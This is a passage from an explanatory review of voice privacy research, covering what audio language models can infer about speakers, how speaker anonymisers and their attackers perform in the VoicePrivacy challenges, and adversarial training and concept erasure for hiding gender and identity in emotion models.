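| Social class | 33% | 27% (4%) | 18% (5%) | 1% (1%) | 37% (17%) |
| Health | 50% | 43% (7%) | 42% (1%) | 49% (0%) | 45% (11%) |

Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni did better on education and weight than the open models did on average in the original study, which may be a real improvement. The income scores are less convincing. Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.7%, almost the same as MERaLION, which barely used the audio, although Wang, Liu and colleagues cite that score as an example of accuracy well above chance. GPT-4o-Audio's 50% is based on about ten answers.

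Wang, Liu and colleagues also asked models direct questions about voices that were mostly synthetic and had deliberately obvious traits. The best model sorted speakers into three age groups with 76% accuracy, compared with 95% for human listeners, and told native from non-native accents with 90% accuracy, compared with 98.5%. The best model at recognising emotion was 64% accurate, compared with 91% for people. So a general audio model may recognise a speaker's accent more accurately than the emotion a company asked it to detect.

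Real voices are less clear-cut, particularly for age. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), human raters agreed less about age than about any other quality they rated. Their agreement on age was 0.365, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some models that accept audio still answer mainly from the words. Bartelds and colleagues tested four commercial systems that hold live spoken conversations, using synthetic voices whose accent or age did not match what they were saying. For example, an Australian voice read a passage about Italy. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 attempts per speaker, and when it labelled the Australian voice Italian, its explanation cited sounds that were not in the recording. When older adults' voices read lines written for a small child, it never estimated an adult age in 40 attempts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni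 Plus did better on accents, recognising Indian in 13 of 15 attempts and Australian and French in 10 of 15 each, but it missed Mandarin every time.

Despite these results, the systems might still be able to profile real callers. When an Italian talks about Italy, the voice and the words both suggest the right answer, so a model that follows the words would guess correctly. The results do show that a correct guess about a real person may depend little on the voice, and disguising the voice would not prevent guesses based on the words.

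Recording length probably matters too. *VoiceGiraffe* (2026), a test on very long recordings, reports that leading commercial models identified gender with 92.5% accuracy. Open models scored about 44%, 48.4 points lower, whereas the open models in HearSay averaged 93%. The models in VoiceGiraffe worked from captions describing the audio, and a caption can easily leave out the speaker's gender.

### Traits that affect answers to other questions

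A model can also use a speaker's traits without being asked about them. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave models two recordings of the same script, one in a man's voice and one in a woman's, and asked which speaker suited a job better. Since the candidates were identical in every other way, any consistent preference must come from the voice. The researchers scored the preference as

bias = (choices that fit the stereotype − choices that go against it) ÷ all choices

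Gemini 3 Pro scored +52% in both English and Chinese for jobs that women mostly do. It almost never stayed neutral, so it must have picked the woman's voice about three times in four. Part of this bias came from the test format, which pushed models to choose. When the researchers added a neutral option, the average bias across models and tests fell from 14.5% to 8.9%. A model's refusal to state someone's gender is therefore limited protection if it still treats men and women differently.

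### Combining an audio model with a language model

Audio models describe sounds well, but text-only language models usually know more about the world and reason better. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a combination of the two. Their dataset, AP², covers twelve attributes: age, gender, accent, health, habits, personality, social preferences, social class, income, occupation, education and marital status. Each profile has several clips, including background sounds such as cutlery at a dinner table.

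The study compared a language model that had only transcripts and written descriptions of the sounds, an audio model on its own, and a combination of the two, in which the language model checked the audio model's guesses and merged the results from different clips. The table shows a selection of the scores, which run from 0 to 100.

| Attribute | Language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Audio model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Combination |
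|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Accent | 23.4 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| Health | 45.4 | 78.6 | 97.8 |
| Income | 83.5 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
| Occupation | 76.9 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Marital status | 79.1 | 66.0 | 95.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 69.6 | 76.9 | 86.7 |

Combining the audio model with a language model helped most where a guess needed both sound and reasoning, as with marital status. An attacker can therefore get by with a mediocre audio model if a better language model can query it.

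The scores are not percentages of correct answers. A near miss on income earns partial credit, so always guessing a middling income would score quite well. For accent, occupation and personality, another language model rated how similar the guess was to the truth. The combination scored 89.8 in a comparison with 50 people, who averaged 67.3 but judged only three profiles.

The bigger problem is that none of the subjects are real people. The table's results come from 80 profiles that the researchers made by combining volunteers' voices with randomly chosen traits and clips typical of those traits. Experts picked a clip for an occupation because it sounded like that occupation, so the models were partly recovering the experts' associations. But the random mixing may have made the task harder, because it broke the real links between accent, schooling and income that an attacker could exploit.

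The other 40 subjects are characters from six American television dramas that began after September 2024, too late for most of the models to have read about them in training. The combination again scored highest on every attribute. But writers and sound designers want viewers to work out quickly who is rich, ill or divorced, and actors perform an illness the way audiences expect it to sound. Recordings from a real person's kitchen may not contain such clear clues. The models were picking up intended signals, so their scores are an upper estimate of what a hidden microphone would reveal.

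### Illness

*Privacy in Speech Technology* (2023), a tutorial on the field, lists health among the private information in speech, but there is still only weak evidence that general audio models can infer a speaker's health.

HearSay's health test uses 1,452 clips of sounds such as coughs, sighs and laughter, with no speech. The examples of success include a model calling someone ill because of a deep sigh. No model beat chance on health in the original test or in the retest by Wang, Liu and colleagues. These results provide little evidence about whether a voice reveals depression or Parkinson's disease, since healthy people also sigh.

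In a preliminary experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues tested models on speech from patients with six diseases, including movement disorders. Qwen2-Audio identified the disease 48.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 26.5%, and another model did worse than guessing. But the researchers had merged three collections of recordings, which probably differ in their equipment and in what the speakers were asked to say. A model could do well by recognising which collection a recording came from, much as the depression detectors in earlier experiments did well by recognising the patients.

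Obvious symptoms are easier to detect. When Wang, Liu and colleagues asked about synthetic slurred speech, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 3 Pro both detected the slurring about 93% of the time. Alcohol, a stroke and a lifelong speech disorder can all cause slurring, so detecting it falls well short of a diagnosis, but an insurer or employer may not care about the difference.

None of these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary callers, most of whom are well. When few callers are ill, most of a detector's warnings can be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector recognises 80% of people with depression and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. If 50 of 1,000 callers have depression, it flags 40 of them and 190 of the other 950, so only 40 of its 230 warnings, or 17%, are right. The same detector would be 80% accurate in a laboratory test with equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers.

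*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark for assessing health from voices. The benchmark's creators warn that unbalanced data may lead to unfair or unsafe medical recommendations, especially from general-purpose commercial models. Wrong guesses can also harm privacy. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson (2026) note in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* that a wrong guess still helps to track someone if the software makes it every time.

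### What a conversation adds

Nearly all of these tests use one speaker at a time, but call centres, meetings and homes produce conversations, which privacy research has mostly overlooked. *Privacy in Spoken Interaction* (Bijmold, Korenevskaia and Larson, 2026) surveys what software can infer from people talking together, and argues that interaction reveals information that might not be apparent in isolated speech.

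Korenevskaia (2026), in *Challenges in Multi-Speaker Privacy*, gives examples from earlier research. One project identified the kinds of interaction between colleagues from their conversations and posture. Another estimated how cohesive a small group was, and a third predicted whether a group was mixed or single-sex from how its members took turns. Turn-taking depends on timing, so altering each person's voice would leave it largely intact.

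Recordings of conversations can also include people who never agreed to be recorded. Korenevskaia describes how the app of the Spanish football league, LaLiga, turned on users' microphones to find bars showing matches without a licence. The app could pick up anyone nearby, and the league was fined. A smart speaker can also record guests in a home without their agreement, though they can usually see the device.

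A shared device would have to recognise voices to keep one user's secrets from another. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested models on this using recordings of 18 people. One speaker told a model a secret, and then either the same speaker or someone else asked about it. Gemini 3 Pro responded correctly in 77% of the English cases, while most open models were close to the 50% expected by chance. Better voice recognition would help keep secrets between members of a household, but it would also let the operator identify them.

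### Refusals and stated rules

*AURAL* (2026) sets an unusually specific rule for the reasoning examples used to train its speech model. The rule excludes inferences about lasting personality, illness and social status, and allows age, gender and accent only as impressions of the sound that affect the reply, as when a child's voice calls for simpler wording. The paper acknowledges that the models that wrote the examples may have passed on biased impressions of these traits. The rule covers what the model learns to say, so the encoder may still pass on information about illness or class.

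Wang, Liu and colleagues note that vendors of the large commercial models do not publish what their safety training contains, so researchers have to infer the rules from the refusals. The refusals do not follow an obvious order of sensitivity. In HearSay, GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 20% of those about health. In the retest, its refusal rate for questions about education fell from 65% to 21%. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, since HearSay's appendix lists the smaller GPT-4o-mini-audio.

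Google's newer models refused much less often than its older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 46% of the income questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash 61%, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 3% and Gemini 3 Flash 0.2%. The retest may explain some of the drop, because it began by reminding the models that the speaker's identity and delivery could matter, which may have encouraged them to answer. Even so, refusals do not necessarily become more common as models improve.

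An operator can make a model refuse more often by instructing it to respect privacy. When Wang, Lin and colleagues tried this on six models, average refusal rates rose from 28% to 99.9% for questions about a speaker's income and from 5% to 58% for education, but stayed at 0.9% for gender. The models seem to treat a speaker's gender as an ordinary observation, as most people do, but a company could still use the answer to sort customers.

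Wang, Yang and colleagues tried two stronger measures. Showing the models examples with deliberately wrong labels reduced the combination's average score from 86.7 to 58.3, but an attacker running their own copy of a model would have no reason to include those examples. Adding speech-like noise to the recording gave better protection. The noise also stops people from understanding the words, so it is useful against a hidden microphone but not during a phone call.

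Someone with access to a speech-capable system can look for a speaker's traits inside it as well as in what the model says. Sepanta and Brutti (2026), in *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, trained a classifier to recover traits such as age, gender, accent and emotional state at different stages between the recording and the language model. They also tried masking chosen traits. Both the leakage and the benefit of masking varied with the stage and the trait, so a developer who masks accent successfully at one stage cannot assume that the same method will work for age, or for accent at another stage.

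Bartelds and colleagues cite earlier research in which the language model did not use some of the vocal detail it received from the encoder. A model may therefore be unable to name an accent that a simple classifier could still detect from an earlier layer. A test that only asks the model questions would miss this information leak.

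## Does hiding the speaker's identity protect the speaker?

A caller may be willing to let a company know what they said, and even how they felt, but not who they are. Speaker anonymisation alters the voice in a recording to prevent anyone from matching it to the speaker, while keeping the words. A phone could do this before sending the recording, so the caller would not have to rely on the company to build an emotion model that discards speaker information.

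Most anonymisers extract separate representations of the speech sounds and the speaker's voice from a recording, and usually measure the pitch as well. They then replace the speaker's voice with that of a "pseudo-speaker", which may be a real person's voice, a blend of several people's voices or an invented one, and convert the result back into sound. A cruder method transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read out the transcript.

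### What the VoicePrivacy Challenge tests

The VoicePrivacy Challenge has compared anonymisers since 2020. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 edition, the first to require systems to preserve emotion as well as words. One reason was that call centres may want outside firms to analyse their calls. Thirteen teams entered 36 systems.

The test assumes an attacker who has several recordings of each known speaker and a copy of the anonymiser. The attacker anonymises those recordings so that they have the same distortions as the recordings to be identified. The attacker also anonymises 104,014 utterances by 921 other people and uses them to train a program that scores how alike two voices are. Any pair that scores above a threshold counts as a match.

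A low threshold produces false matches, and a high one misses true matches. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common:

EER = false matches ÷ all different-speaker pairs = missed matches ÷ all same-speaker pairs

An EER of 0% means the attacker always tells speakers apart, and 50% means the attacker does no better than chance, so a higher EER means better protection for the speaker. The 2024 test had 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. At an EER of 40%, the attacker would find about 600 of the true matches but also declare about 8,260 false ones, so only 7% of the declared matches would be right. At the 4.6% EER measured on unprotected recordings, about half would be right.

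The table shows five of the entries. Emotion scores are UARs over four emotions, so chance is 25%. The last column is the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong.

| System | EER | Emotion UAR | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected recordings | 4.6% | 71% | 1.9% |
| Transcribe, then read out (Johns Hopkins) | 49.5% | 31% | 3.8% |
| Swap in similar sounds (Johns Hopkins) | 6.9% | 57% | 3.1% |
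| Random choice of those two (Johns Hopkins) | 41.3% | 47% | 3.2% |
| Blended voices plus emotion features (LongYuan) | 34.5% | 61% | 2.4% |
| Neural audio codec (NPU-NTU) | 40.4% | 61% | 3.2% |

The Johns Hopkins entries show most clearly the trade-off between hiding the speaker and preserving emotion. The first reads out a transcript, which hid the speaker almost perfectly, but the emotion classifier did little better than chance and recognised almost none of the sad recordings. The second replaces each short slice of speech with the average of the four most similar slices from another speaker, which kept much of the emotion but gave the speaker hardly any protection. The third picks one of these two methods at random for each utterance.

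The codec entry looks like the best compromise, but the team did not anonymise the attacker's training data as the rules required, which may have weakened the attacker and inflated the EER.

The size of the trade-off depends on how the system is built. One of the organisers' sample systems had nearly the same EER as the LongYuan entry (34.3%), but an emotion score of only 38%. LongYuan scored higher on emotion by extracting emotion features from the original recording and adding them to the new voice.

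An average EER can also hide large differences between people. On unprotected recordings, the EER was 0.4% for men and 8.8% for women. With one entry, the gap reversed, to 37% for men and 24% for women. The privacy test used calm audiobook readings, while the emotion test used the ten actors of IEMOCAP, so the contest did not measure how well any system hides someone who is shouting or crying.

### What happens when the attacker improves

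An EER describes one attacker's results against one system. In *LiveAnon*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their anonymiser for live conversations against two attackers. The attacker trained on ordinary speech had an EER of 48.8%, close to guessing, while the one trained on the anonymiser's output had an EER of 32.3%.

A follow-up contest invited teams to attack seven of the 2024 systems. According to Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, the best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, mostly by adapting speaker recognition models that had already trained on large amounts of speech. The organisers concluded that the 2024 results had overestimated privacy, although the best systems still had EERs above 25%. (The conclusion of the later report on the 2024 edition says that four leading systems fell below 20%, which does not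 fit, since all four began above 40%.)

The fourth edition began in March 2026. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) describes a stronger attacker, which learns from about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices before it adapts to each anonymiser. The edition also adds a track for French, Spanish, English and German speech. After teams submitted their results, the organisers corrected their scoring tools, which lowered EERs on the English track by about 2.5 points on average (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Listen to the Features*). The 2026 figures below come from Kim and colleagues and are lower than those in the original plan.

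| Anonymiser | EER, 2024 test | EER, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted resonances (organisers) | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Phonetic transcript, with altered pitch (organisers) | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| Neural audio codec (organisers) | 30.3% | 13.2% |
| Speech-recognition features plus pitch (organisers) | 34.3% | 18.6% |
| LiveAnon | 32.3% | 18.0% |

The better attacker probably explains much of the fall in EER, but the 2026 test also includes pairs of a man and a woman, which are easier to tell apart if any trace of gender survives. Those pairs lower the EER too, and Kim and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. None of these five systems reaches an EER of 20% on the newer test, and the first gives no protection.

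Systems outside the contest have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025) tested five real-time anonymisers from a US intelligence research programme and found that all leaked identity. With the best, the attacker identified speakers only slightly better than chance. With the weakest, the true speaker was among the attacker's top 50 candidates 45% of the time.

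### Why keeping the emotion helps the attacker

The pitch, loudness and timing that carry emotion also differ between speakers, so keeping them can make a speaker easier to identify. Two of the organisers' multilingual sample systems in the 2026 edition transcribe the speech and synthesise it in a new voice. One also copies the original pitch, loudness and length of each sound, with some alterations, while the other uses values generated by the synthesiser. The system that copied them had an average EER of 11.8%, compared with 40.5% for the other.

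The copied melody and rhythm gave away the speaker but preserved little emotion. Unweighted average recall (UAR) for emotion was 79% on the original recordings, 29% for the system that copied melody and rhythm, and 25%, which is chance, for the one that did not. So an anonymiser can cause most of the privacy loss that comes from keeping someone's way of speaking and still preserve very little emotion.

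Emotion can also remain detectable when a system isn't designed to preserve it. Schneider and colleagues built a system designed only to preserve what a speech-recognition encoder extracts from the recording. Its output sounded robotic and its equal error rate (EER) was between 10% and 20%, but the emotion classifier still reached an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 44%.

There is some evidence that information about emotion can be separated from information about identity. Kim and colleagues compared the representation inside LiveAnon with the one inside an earlier live system. Simple classifiers recognised emotion better from LiveAnon's representation (55% against 40%) and were slightly worse at identifying which of 40 people was speaking (29% against 33%). Random guessing would identify the speaker 2.5% of the time, so both representations still contained a lot of information about identity.

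A system could reach an EER of 50% and still leave traits such as age and accent audible, and the EER does not measure how far these traits narrow down who is speaking. The organisers of the 2024 contest consider preserving emotion generally compatible with European data protection law, provided that nobody can link the emotion back to the individual and that it reveals no sensitive health information. Whether nobody can make that link depends partly on what else remains in the recording.

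### How many people share a profile

Statisticians who publish records about individuals have long used a measure called k-anonymity. A person's k is the number of people in the dataset, including that person, who have the same combination of attributes, so a person with a k of 1 is unique. If three people in the dataset are middle-aged British actresses, k is 3 for each of them, and an attacker who knows only those facts has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right one.

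In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia applied this to 72 celebrities in VoxCeleb2, a collection of speech from YouTube. They described each speaker by gender (two groups), age (three), accent (29, based on nationality) and profession (six), which allows 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 profiles. If every profile were equally common, about 93% of the speakers would have a unique profile. Only 28 (39%) did, because celebrities cluster in a few nationalities and professions.

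The researchers then inferred the four attributes from an average of about 340 recorded utterances per speaker. The classifiers were almost always right about gender, and they were right 83% of the time for age, 75% for accent and 60% for profession.

| Size of the group sharing a profile | Speakers, true attributes | Speakers, inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unique) | 28 (38.9%) | 23 (31.9%) |
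| Fewer than 3 | 40 (55.6%) | 31 (43.1%) |
| Fewer than 5 | 47 (65.3%) | 49 (68.1%) |
| Fewer than 10 | 52 (72.2%) | 58 (80.6%) |

The classifiers' mistakes made fewer people unique, as one would expect, but they also left more people in groups smaller than five, which the researchers treat as the acceptable minimum. That increase is only two people, but the increase for groups smaller than ten is six, which is better evidence that mistakes can leave people more exposed.

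Classifier errors cause both effects. Suppose ten speakers share a profile and the classifier gets three of their accents wrong, each in a different way. The group shrinks to seven, and the other three may now be alone in their new profiles. A speaker with a rare accent, however, may join a larger group if the classifier labels them American. With only one utterance per person, the classifier's guesses moved 20.4% of the speakers from a group of at least ten into a smaller one and moved nobody the other way.

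### Why a wrong guess can still identify someone

An attacker can link two recordings of a speaker if a classifier gives both the same distinctive label, even a wrong one. If a classifier always labels a 50-year-old teacher from Lahore as a young American athlete, and nobody else in the dataset gets that profile, the attacker can tell that her recordings come from the same person. If one of them also contains her name, the attacker can attach it to all the others. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how stable an inferred profile is from one utterance to the next, as well as how accurate it is.

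The choice of pseudo-speaker affects how stable the profile is. In the first two VoicePrivacy contests, each speaker had their own pseudo-voice, which could itself link that person's recordings. Since 2024, systems have had to either choose a pseudo-speaker independently for each utterance or use a single voice for everybody. Random choice should make guesses about a speaker's gender and age vary between utterances, while a single voice should push them towards the same answer for everyone. Both methods leave the speaker's vocabulary unchanged, and many systems also preserve some of the speaker's accent and rhythm. LiveAnon uses a single voice, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied whether an attacker could still link one person's recordings from its output.

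### The re-identification attack

Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia also simulated an attacker who has one utterance from each unknown speaker and a set of 72 people to match them with. The attacker infers the four attributes from the utterance and looks for people with the same profile, picking one at random if there are several. Pure guessing would fail 98.6% of the time. Even an attacker who knew all four attributes would fail about 46% of the time, because many speakers share a profile.

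The table shows how often the attack failed. In the middle column, the attacker knew the true attributes of the 72 people. In the last column, the attacker had inferred them from other, unprotected recordings.

| The unknown speaker's recording | Failures, true attributes | Failures, inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 72% | 67% |
| Shifted resonances | 76% | 78% |
| Phonetic transcript, with altered pitch | 62% | 82% |
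| Neural audio codec | 70% | 71% |
| Speech-recognition features plus pitch | 58% | 82% |

On unprotected speech, the attacker did better with inferred attributes than with true ones. The researchers attribute this to consistent errors. If the classifier mistakes someone's accent in the same way in both recordings, the two profiles still match. The gap is only five points, and results varied by three or four points between samples, so this is modest support for the idea.

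The figures for anonymised speech are harder to trust. An attacker must get all four attributes right to match someone's true profile, so the attack cannot succeed more often than the least accurate classifier. On speech from the phonetic-transcript system, the profession classifier was right only 26% of the time, yet the attack's reported success rate was 38% (a 62% failure rate). The speech-recognition system has the same problem. The paper does not say how it scored speakers whose predicted profile matched nobody. If it left them out, a real attacker would fail more often than the table suggests, probably in both columns.

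In the last column, at least, every anonymiser made the attack harder, as expected. If those figures are right, the attacker still identified between 18% and 29% of the anonymised speakers, compared with 1.4% by guessing.

### How far the results carry over

Some of the study's limits make the attack look weaker than it could be. The attacker had no access to the anonymiser, so the classifiers learned only from ordinary speech. Training on anonymised speech greatly helped attackers in the VoicePrivacy tests and would probably help here too. The attacker also needed an exact match on all four attributes, although three would often narrow the list of possible speakers. The profile did not include emotion, which the 2024 and 2026 contests require systems to preserve. A habit of sounding angry might help identify someone, even though a single angry call would help little.

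The small number of speakers makes identification look easier than it would be in a large group. The researchers argue that 72 speakers are enough because earlier work has shown that a few attributes can single people out even in large datasets. But that depends on how many people are in the dataset and how detailed the attributes are. Among a million callers, 1,044 profiles would each fit about 960 people on average, and these four attributes would rarely identify anyone without an unusual combination. The speakers were also celebrities, whose nationality and profession are on Wikipedia.

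An employer's position is much closer to that of the attacker in the study. A firm with 72 staff that collected anonymised voice messages about working conditions would already know everyone's gender, age, nationality and job, and that each speaker was one of those 72 people.

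## Can a model be trained to forget gender and identity?

A developer can train an emotion model so that its representation keeps information about emotion but as little as possible about the speaker. Unlike anonymisation, which changes the voice before analysis, this leaves the recording unchanged. The usual method is adversarial training, in which one part of the network learns to predict a trait while another learns to make that trait unpredictable.

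### How gradient reversal works

Jaiswal and Mower Provost added a gender classifier to their emotion network. It predicts the speaker's gender from the representation that the encoder produces. With ordinary training, the encoder would learn to keep gender information because that would help the classifier. To prevent this, they put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the gender classifier.

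This layer changes nothing when a recording passes through the network. During training, gradients pass from the classifiers back to the encoder, and the layer multiplies the gender gradient by −λ, where λ sets the strength of the effect. The gender classifier receives the gradient before it is reversed, so it learns to predict gender better, while the encoder receives the reversed gradient and learns to make gender harder to predict.

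Suppose that for one encoder parameter the gradient of the emotion error is −0.1 and the gradient of the gender error is −0.5, so raising the parameter would reduce both errors. With λ at 0.5, the reversed gender gradient is +0.25 and the total is +0.15. Training therefore lowers the parameter, which helps hide gender but slightly reduces emotion accuracy. With λ at 0.1, the total is −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05, so training raises the parameter.

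The whole procedure aims at

min over θ_M, max over θ_D of [χ(ŷ, y) − λ × χ(b̂, b)]

Here y is the emotion label and ŷ the predicted emotion, while b is the speaker's gender and b̂ the predicted gender. θ_M contains the parameters of the encoder and the emotion classifier, and θ_D those of the gender classifier. χ is the cross-entropy error, which for one recording is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. Training adjusts θ_M to reduce the expression and θ_D to increase it. Because the gender classifier's error is subtracted, the gender classifier can increase the expression only by reducing that error.

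For example, if λ is 0.5 and the emotion classifier gives the right emotion a probability of 0.6, the emotion error is 0.51. If the gender classifier gives the right gender a probability of 0.9, its error is 0.11 and the expression comes to 0.46. If the encoder changes so that the gender classifier can only give the right gender a probability of 0.5, its error rises to 0.69 and the expression falls to 0.16. To hide several traits at once, a developer subtracts one such term for each trait.

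### What it achieved on emotion models

Jaiswal and Mower Provost kept only models whose built-in gender classifier had fallen to chance, then attacked them with a separately trained network, as they had done with the undefended models. The table gives the results for activation models as UARs, where chance is 50% for gender and 33% for emotion.

| Input | Collection | Gender attacker, before | Gender attacker, after | Emotion, before | Emotion, after |
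|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | MSP-Improv | 65% | 56% | 63% | 60% |
| Voice | MSP-Podcast | 68% | 56% | 70% | 69% |
| Voice | IEMOCAP | 70% | 57% | 67% | 69% |
| Voice | MuSE | 67% | 55% | 63% | 60% |
| Words | IEMOCAP | 61% | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| Words | MuSE | 62% | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| Both | IEMOCAP | 70% | 59% | 68% | 68% |
| Both | MuSE | 69% | 57% | 66% | 65% |

The defence removed most of the attacker's advantage over guessing, and emotion recognition lost at most three points. But the attacker still beat chance in every row, even though the model's own gender classifier could not. The valence models show the same pattern, with attackers' scores falling from 55–68% to 52–55%. Any one of the remaining leaks could be noise, particularly on IEMOCAP with its ten speakers, but it is unlikely that all sixteen are.

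Emotion recognition from words improved when models were trained to discard gender information. Jaiswal and Mower Provost suggest that the models had been relying on associations between gender and emotion that did not hold for new speakers. In a later example from Jaiswal that supports this, an ordinary emotion model gave heavy weight to the word "dress" in one sentence, but models trained to discard gender information did not.

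Raising λ did not steadily improve protection. For the MuSE voice model, the attacker's UAR was 61% with λ at 0.5, 55% at 0.75 and 59% at 1. (One sentence in the paper reverses the order of the first two, but the figures fit only the order given here.) The paper suggests that the strongest setting overfitted, so the encoder learned to hide gender in the training recordings but not in new ones. Putting a separate gender classifier on the voice and word streams lowered the attacker's score by at most two points, but emotion recognition also fell by one or two points, so it is hard to call that an improvement.

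Hiding gender reduced membership inference only slightly, from 71–76% to 67–69%, for activation models that use voice, with or without words. Jaiswal and Mower Provost then replaced the gender classifier with one that predicts which training speaker is talking. This defence is indirect, because training a model to treat people outside its training data like those in it would require recordings of the outsiders. It still cut membership inference to 58–62% for voice and 52–53% for words.

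Training the voice models against gender and identity together kept the gender attacker at 54% to 57% and the membership attacker at 57% to 60%, but lowered emotion recognition by four points on MSP-Improv and MuSE. In the MuSE model that uses both voice and words, adding the identity term made gender slightly easier to recover, with the attacker's UAR rising from 57% to 60%.

*From Sound to Occupancy* (2026), a paper on audio sensors for buildings, reports a much larger side effect. After training to hide speaker identity, only 33.6% of utterances could be matched to the right person among 40 speakers, but the accuracy of predicting sex rose from 66.7% to 85.5%. A developer who tests only for the trait a model was trained to forget could miss that another trait has become easier to predict.

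### Why a classifier at chance proves little

Elazar and Goldberg showed the weakness of this method on text in 2018. They trained a network to tell whether a tweet was positive or negative and used gradient reversal to hide the writer's race, approximated by whether the tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. The two groups were equal in size, so guessing the writer's race would be right 50% of the time.

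| Who predicted race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attacker, no defence | 64.5% |
| The model's own race classifier, during adversarial training | 49.0% |
| New attacker of the same design, same tweets | 56.0% |
| New attacker, tweets that neither had trained on | 59.7% |

The built-in classifier and the new attacker had the same architecture and the same data, yet only the attacker could still detect race. This is likely because the encoder changes throughout training, so the built-in classifier has to keep adapting to new representations. The attacker is trained on the finished encoder, for as long as necessary.

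Elazar and Goldberg found that new attackers could recover race even from the tweets the encoder was trained on (62.2%), so the encoder's failure was not limited to unfamiliar tweets. They also found that the tweets from which attackers identified the writer's race most reliably contained rarer words. The encoder had seen these words too seldom to learn to remove what they revealed.

They then tried to strengthen the defence, but a larger race classifier did not help. With λ raised to 5, sentiment predictions were no better than guessing. Training with five race classifiers at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the sentiment task at all. When the data were skewed so that 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group, the attacker still reached 60.6% against the ordinary defence, and larger classifiers made the leak worse.

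In one of their experiments on gender, the attacker's accuracy was 42.8%. This is weaker protection than it appears, because with two equal groups, reversing the attacker's answers gives 57.2% accuracy. Gradient reversal can encourage this outcome because it rewards the encoder for any increase in the gender classifier's error. In the earlier example, if the classifier gave the right gender a probability of only 0.1, the expression would fall from 0.16 to −0.64, although the representation would still reveal gender almost perfectly.

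Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, correct this by rewarding the encoder when the classifier's probabilities are even across speakers. They also replace the simple speaker classifier of earlier work with ECAPA-TDNN, a network designed to recognise voices, arguing that a weak classifier misses some of what identifies a speaker. On IEMOCAP, unweighted accuracy for emotion (the same measure as UAR) was 56.5% without removing speaker information, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with the new method.

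The gain from speaker removal is uncertain. Choi and colleagues report a mean of 62.7%, but the results they list for the ten rounds of validation average 59.6%, compared with 59.2% for the model without speaker removal. They also did not train a new attacker on the model's representation, so the study does not measure how much information about identity remains in it. Their aim was to recognise the emotions of unfamiliar speakers, and a model can get better at that while its representation can still be used to identify people.

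A complex attack can miss information that a simpler one finds. *VoxGuard* first tested whether anonymised speech still revealed gender and accent by measuring how similar the representations of different recordings were, but the results were unstable, even after further training of the speaker models. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, then identified both traits almost perfectly in one test setup, using representations from an off-the-shelf model. Jaiswal and Mower Provost acknowledge that testing a single attacker provides no guarantee, so their after-defence scores are only lower bounds.

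### Erasing a trait after training

Researchers have also tried to remove a trait from a trained model's representations, a technique called concept erasure. The earlier methods are linear. They find the directions in the representation along which men and women differ on average and remove them. One method can guarantee that no linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, will detect the trait afterwards.

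A more flexible classifier may still find gender in the representation. Suppose that two numbers in the representation have the same sign for every woman and opposite signs for every man, and that each number is positive half the time in both groups. Neither number alone indicates gender, and no weighted sum of the two separates the groups, but their product is positive for every woman and negative for every man. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes protection against such classifiers as largely an open problem.

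Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested erasure methods by trying to recover the erased trait with several kinds of nonlinear classifier and reporting the most accurate result. On versions of the text model BERT fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method left race or gender predictable at 12 to 14 points above chance. Their own method repeatedly reduces a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the representation and the trait are unrelated. After it was applied, every classifier they tried performed at about chance.

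Akbari and colleagues could erase race with little loss in recognising the sentiment of tweets, provided they had the sentiment labels. The loss was larger when the data were skewed, for example if most of the happy tweets came from one group. It was smaller with more capable language models, which suggests that some of the conflict between performing a task and protecting privacy comes from how a particular model arranges information and may ease as models improve.

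*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that loses less of the useful information. One network compresses a representation, and a second rebuilds the original from the compressed version plus the trait. If the second network can rebuild the original when given the gender, the compressed version must have kept everything else. Training also penalizes any remaining dependence on gender. After erasure on short biographies, a classifier could predict gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the method of Akbari and colleagues gave 56% to 61% accuracy for profession.

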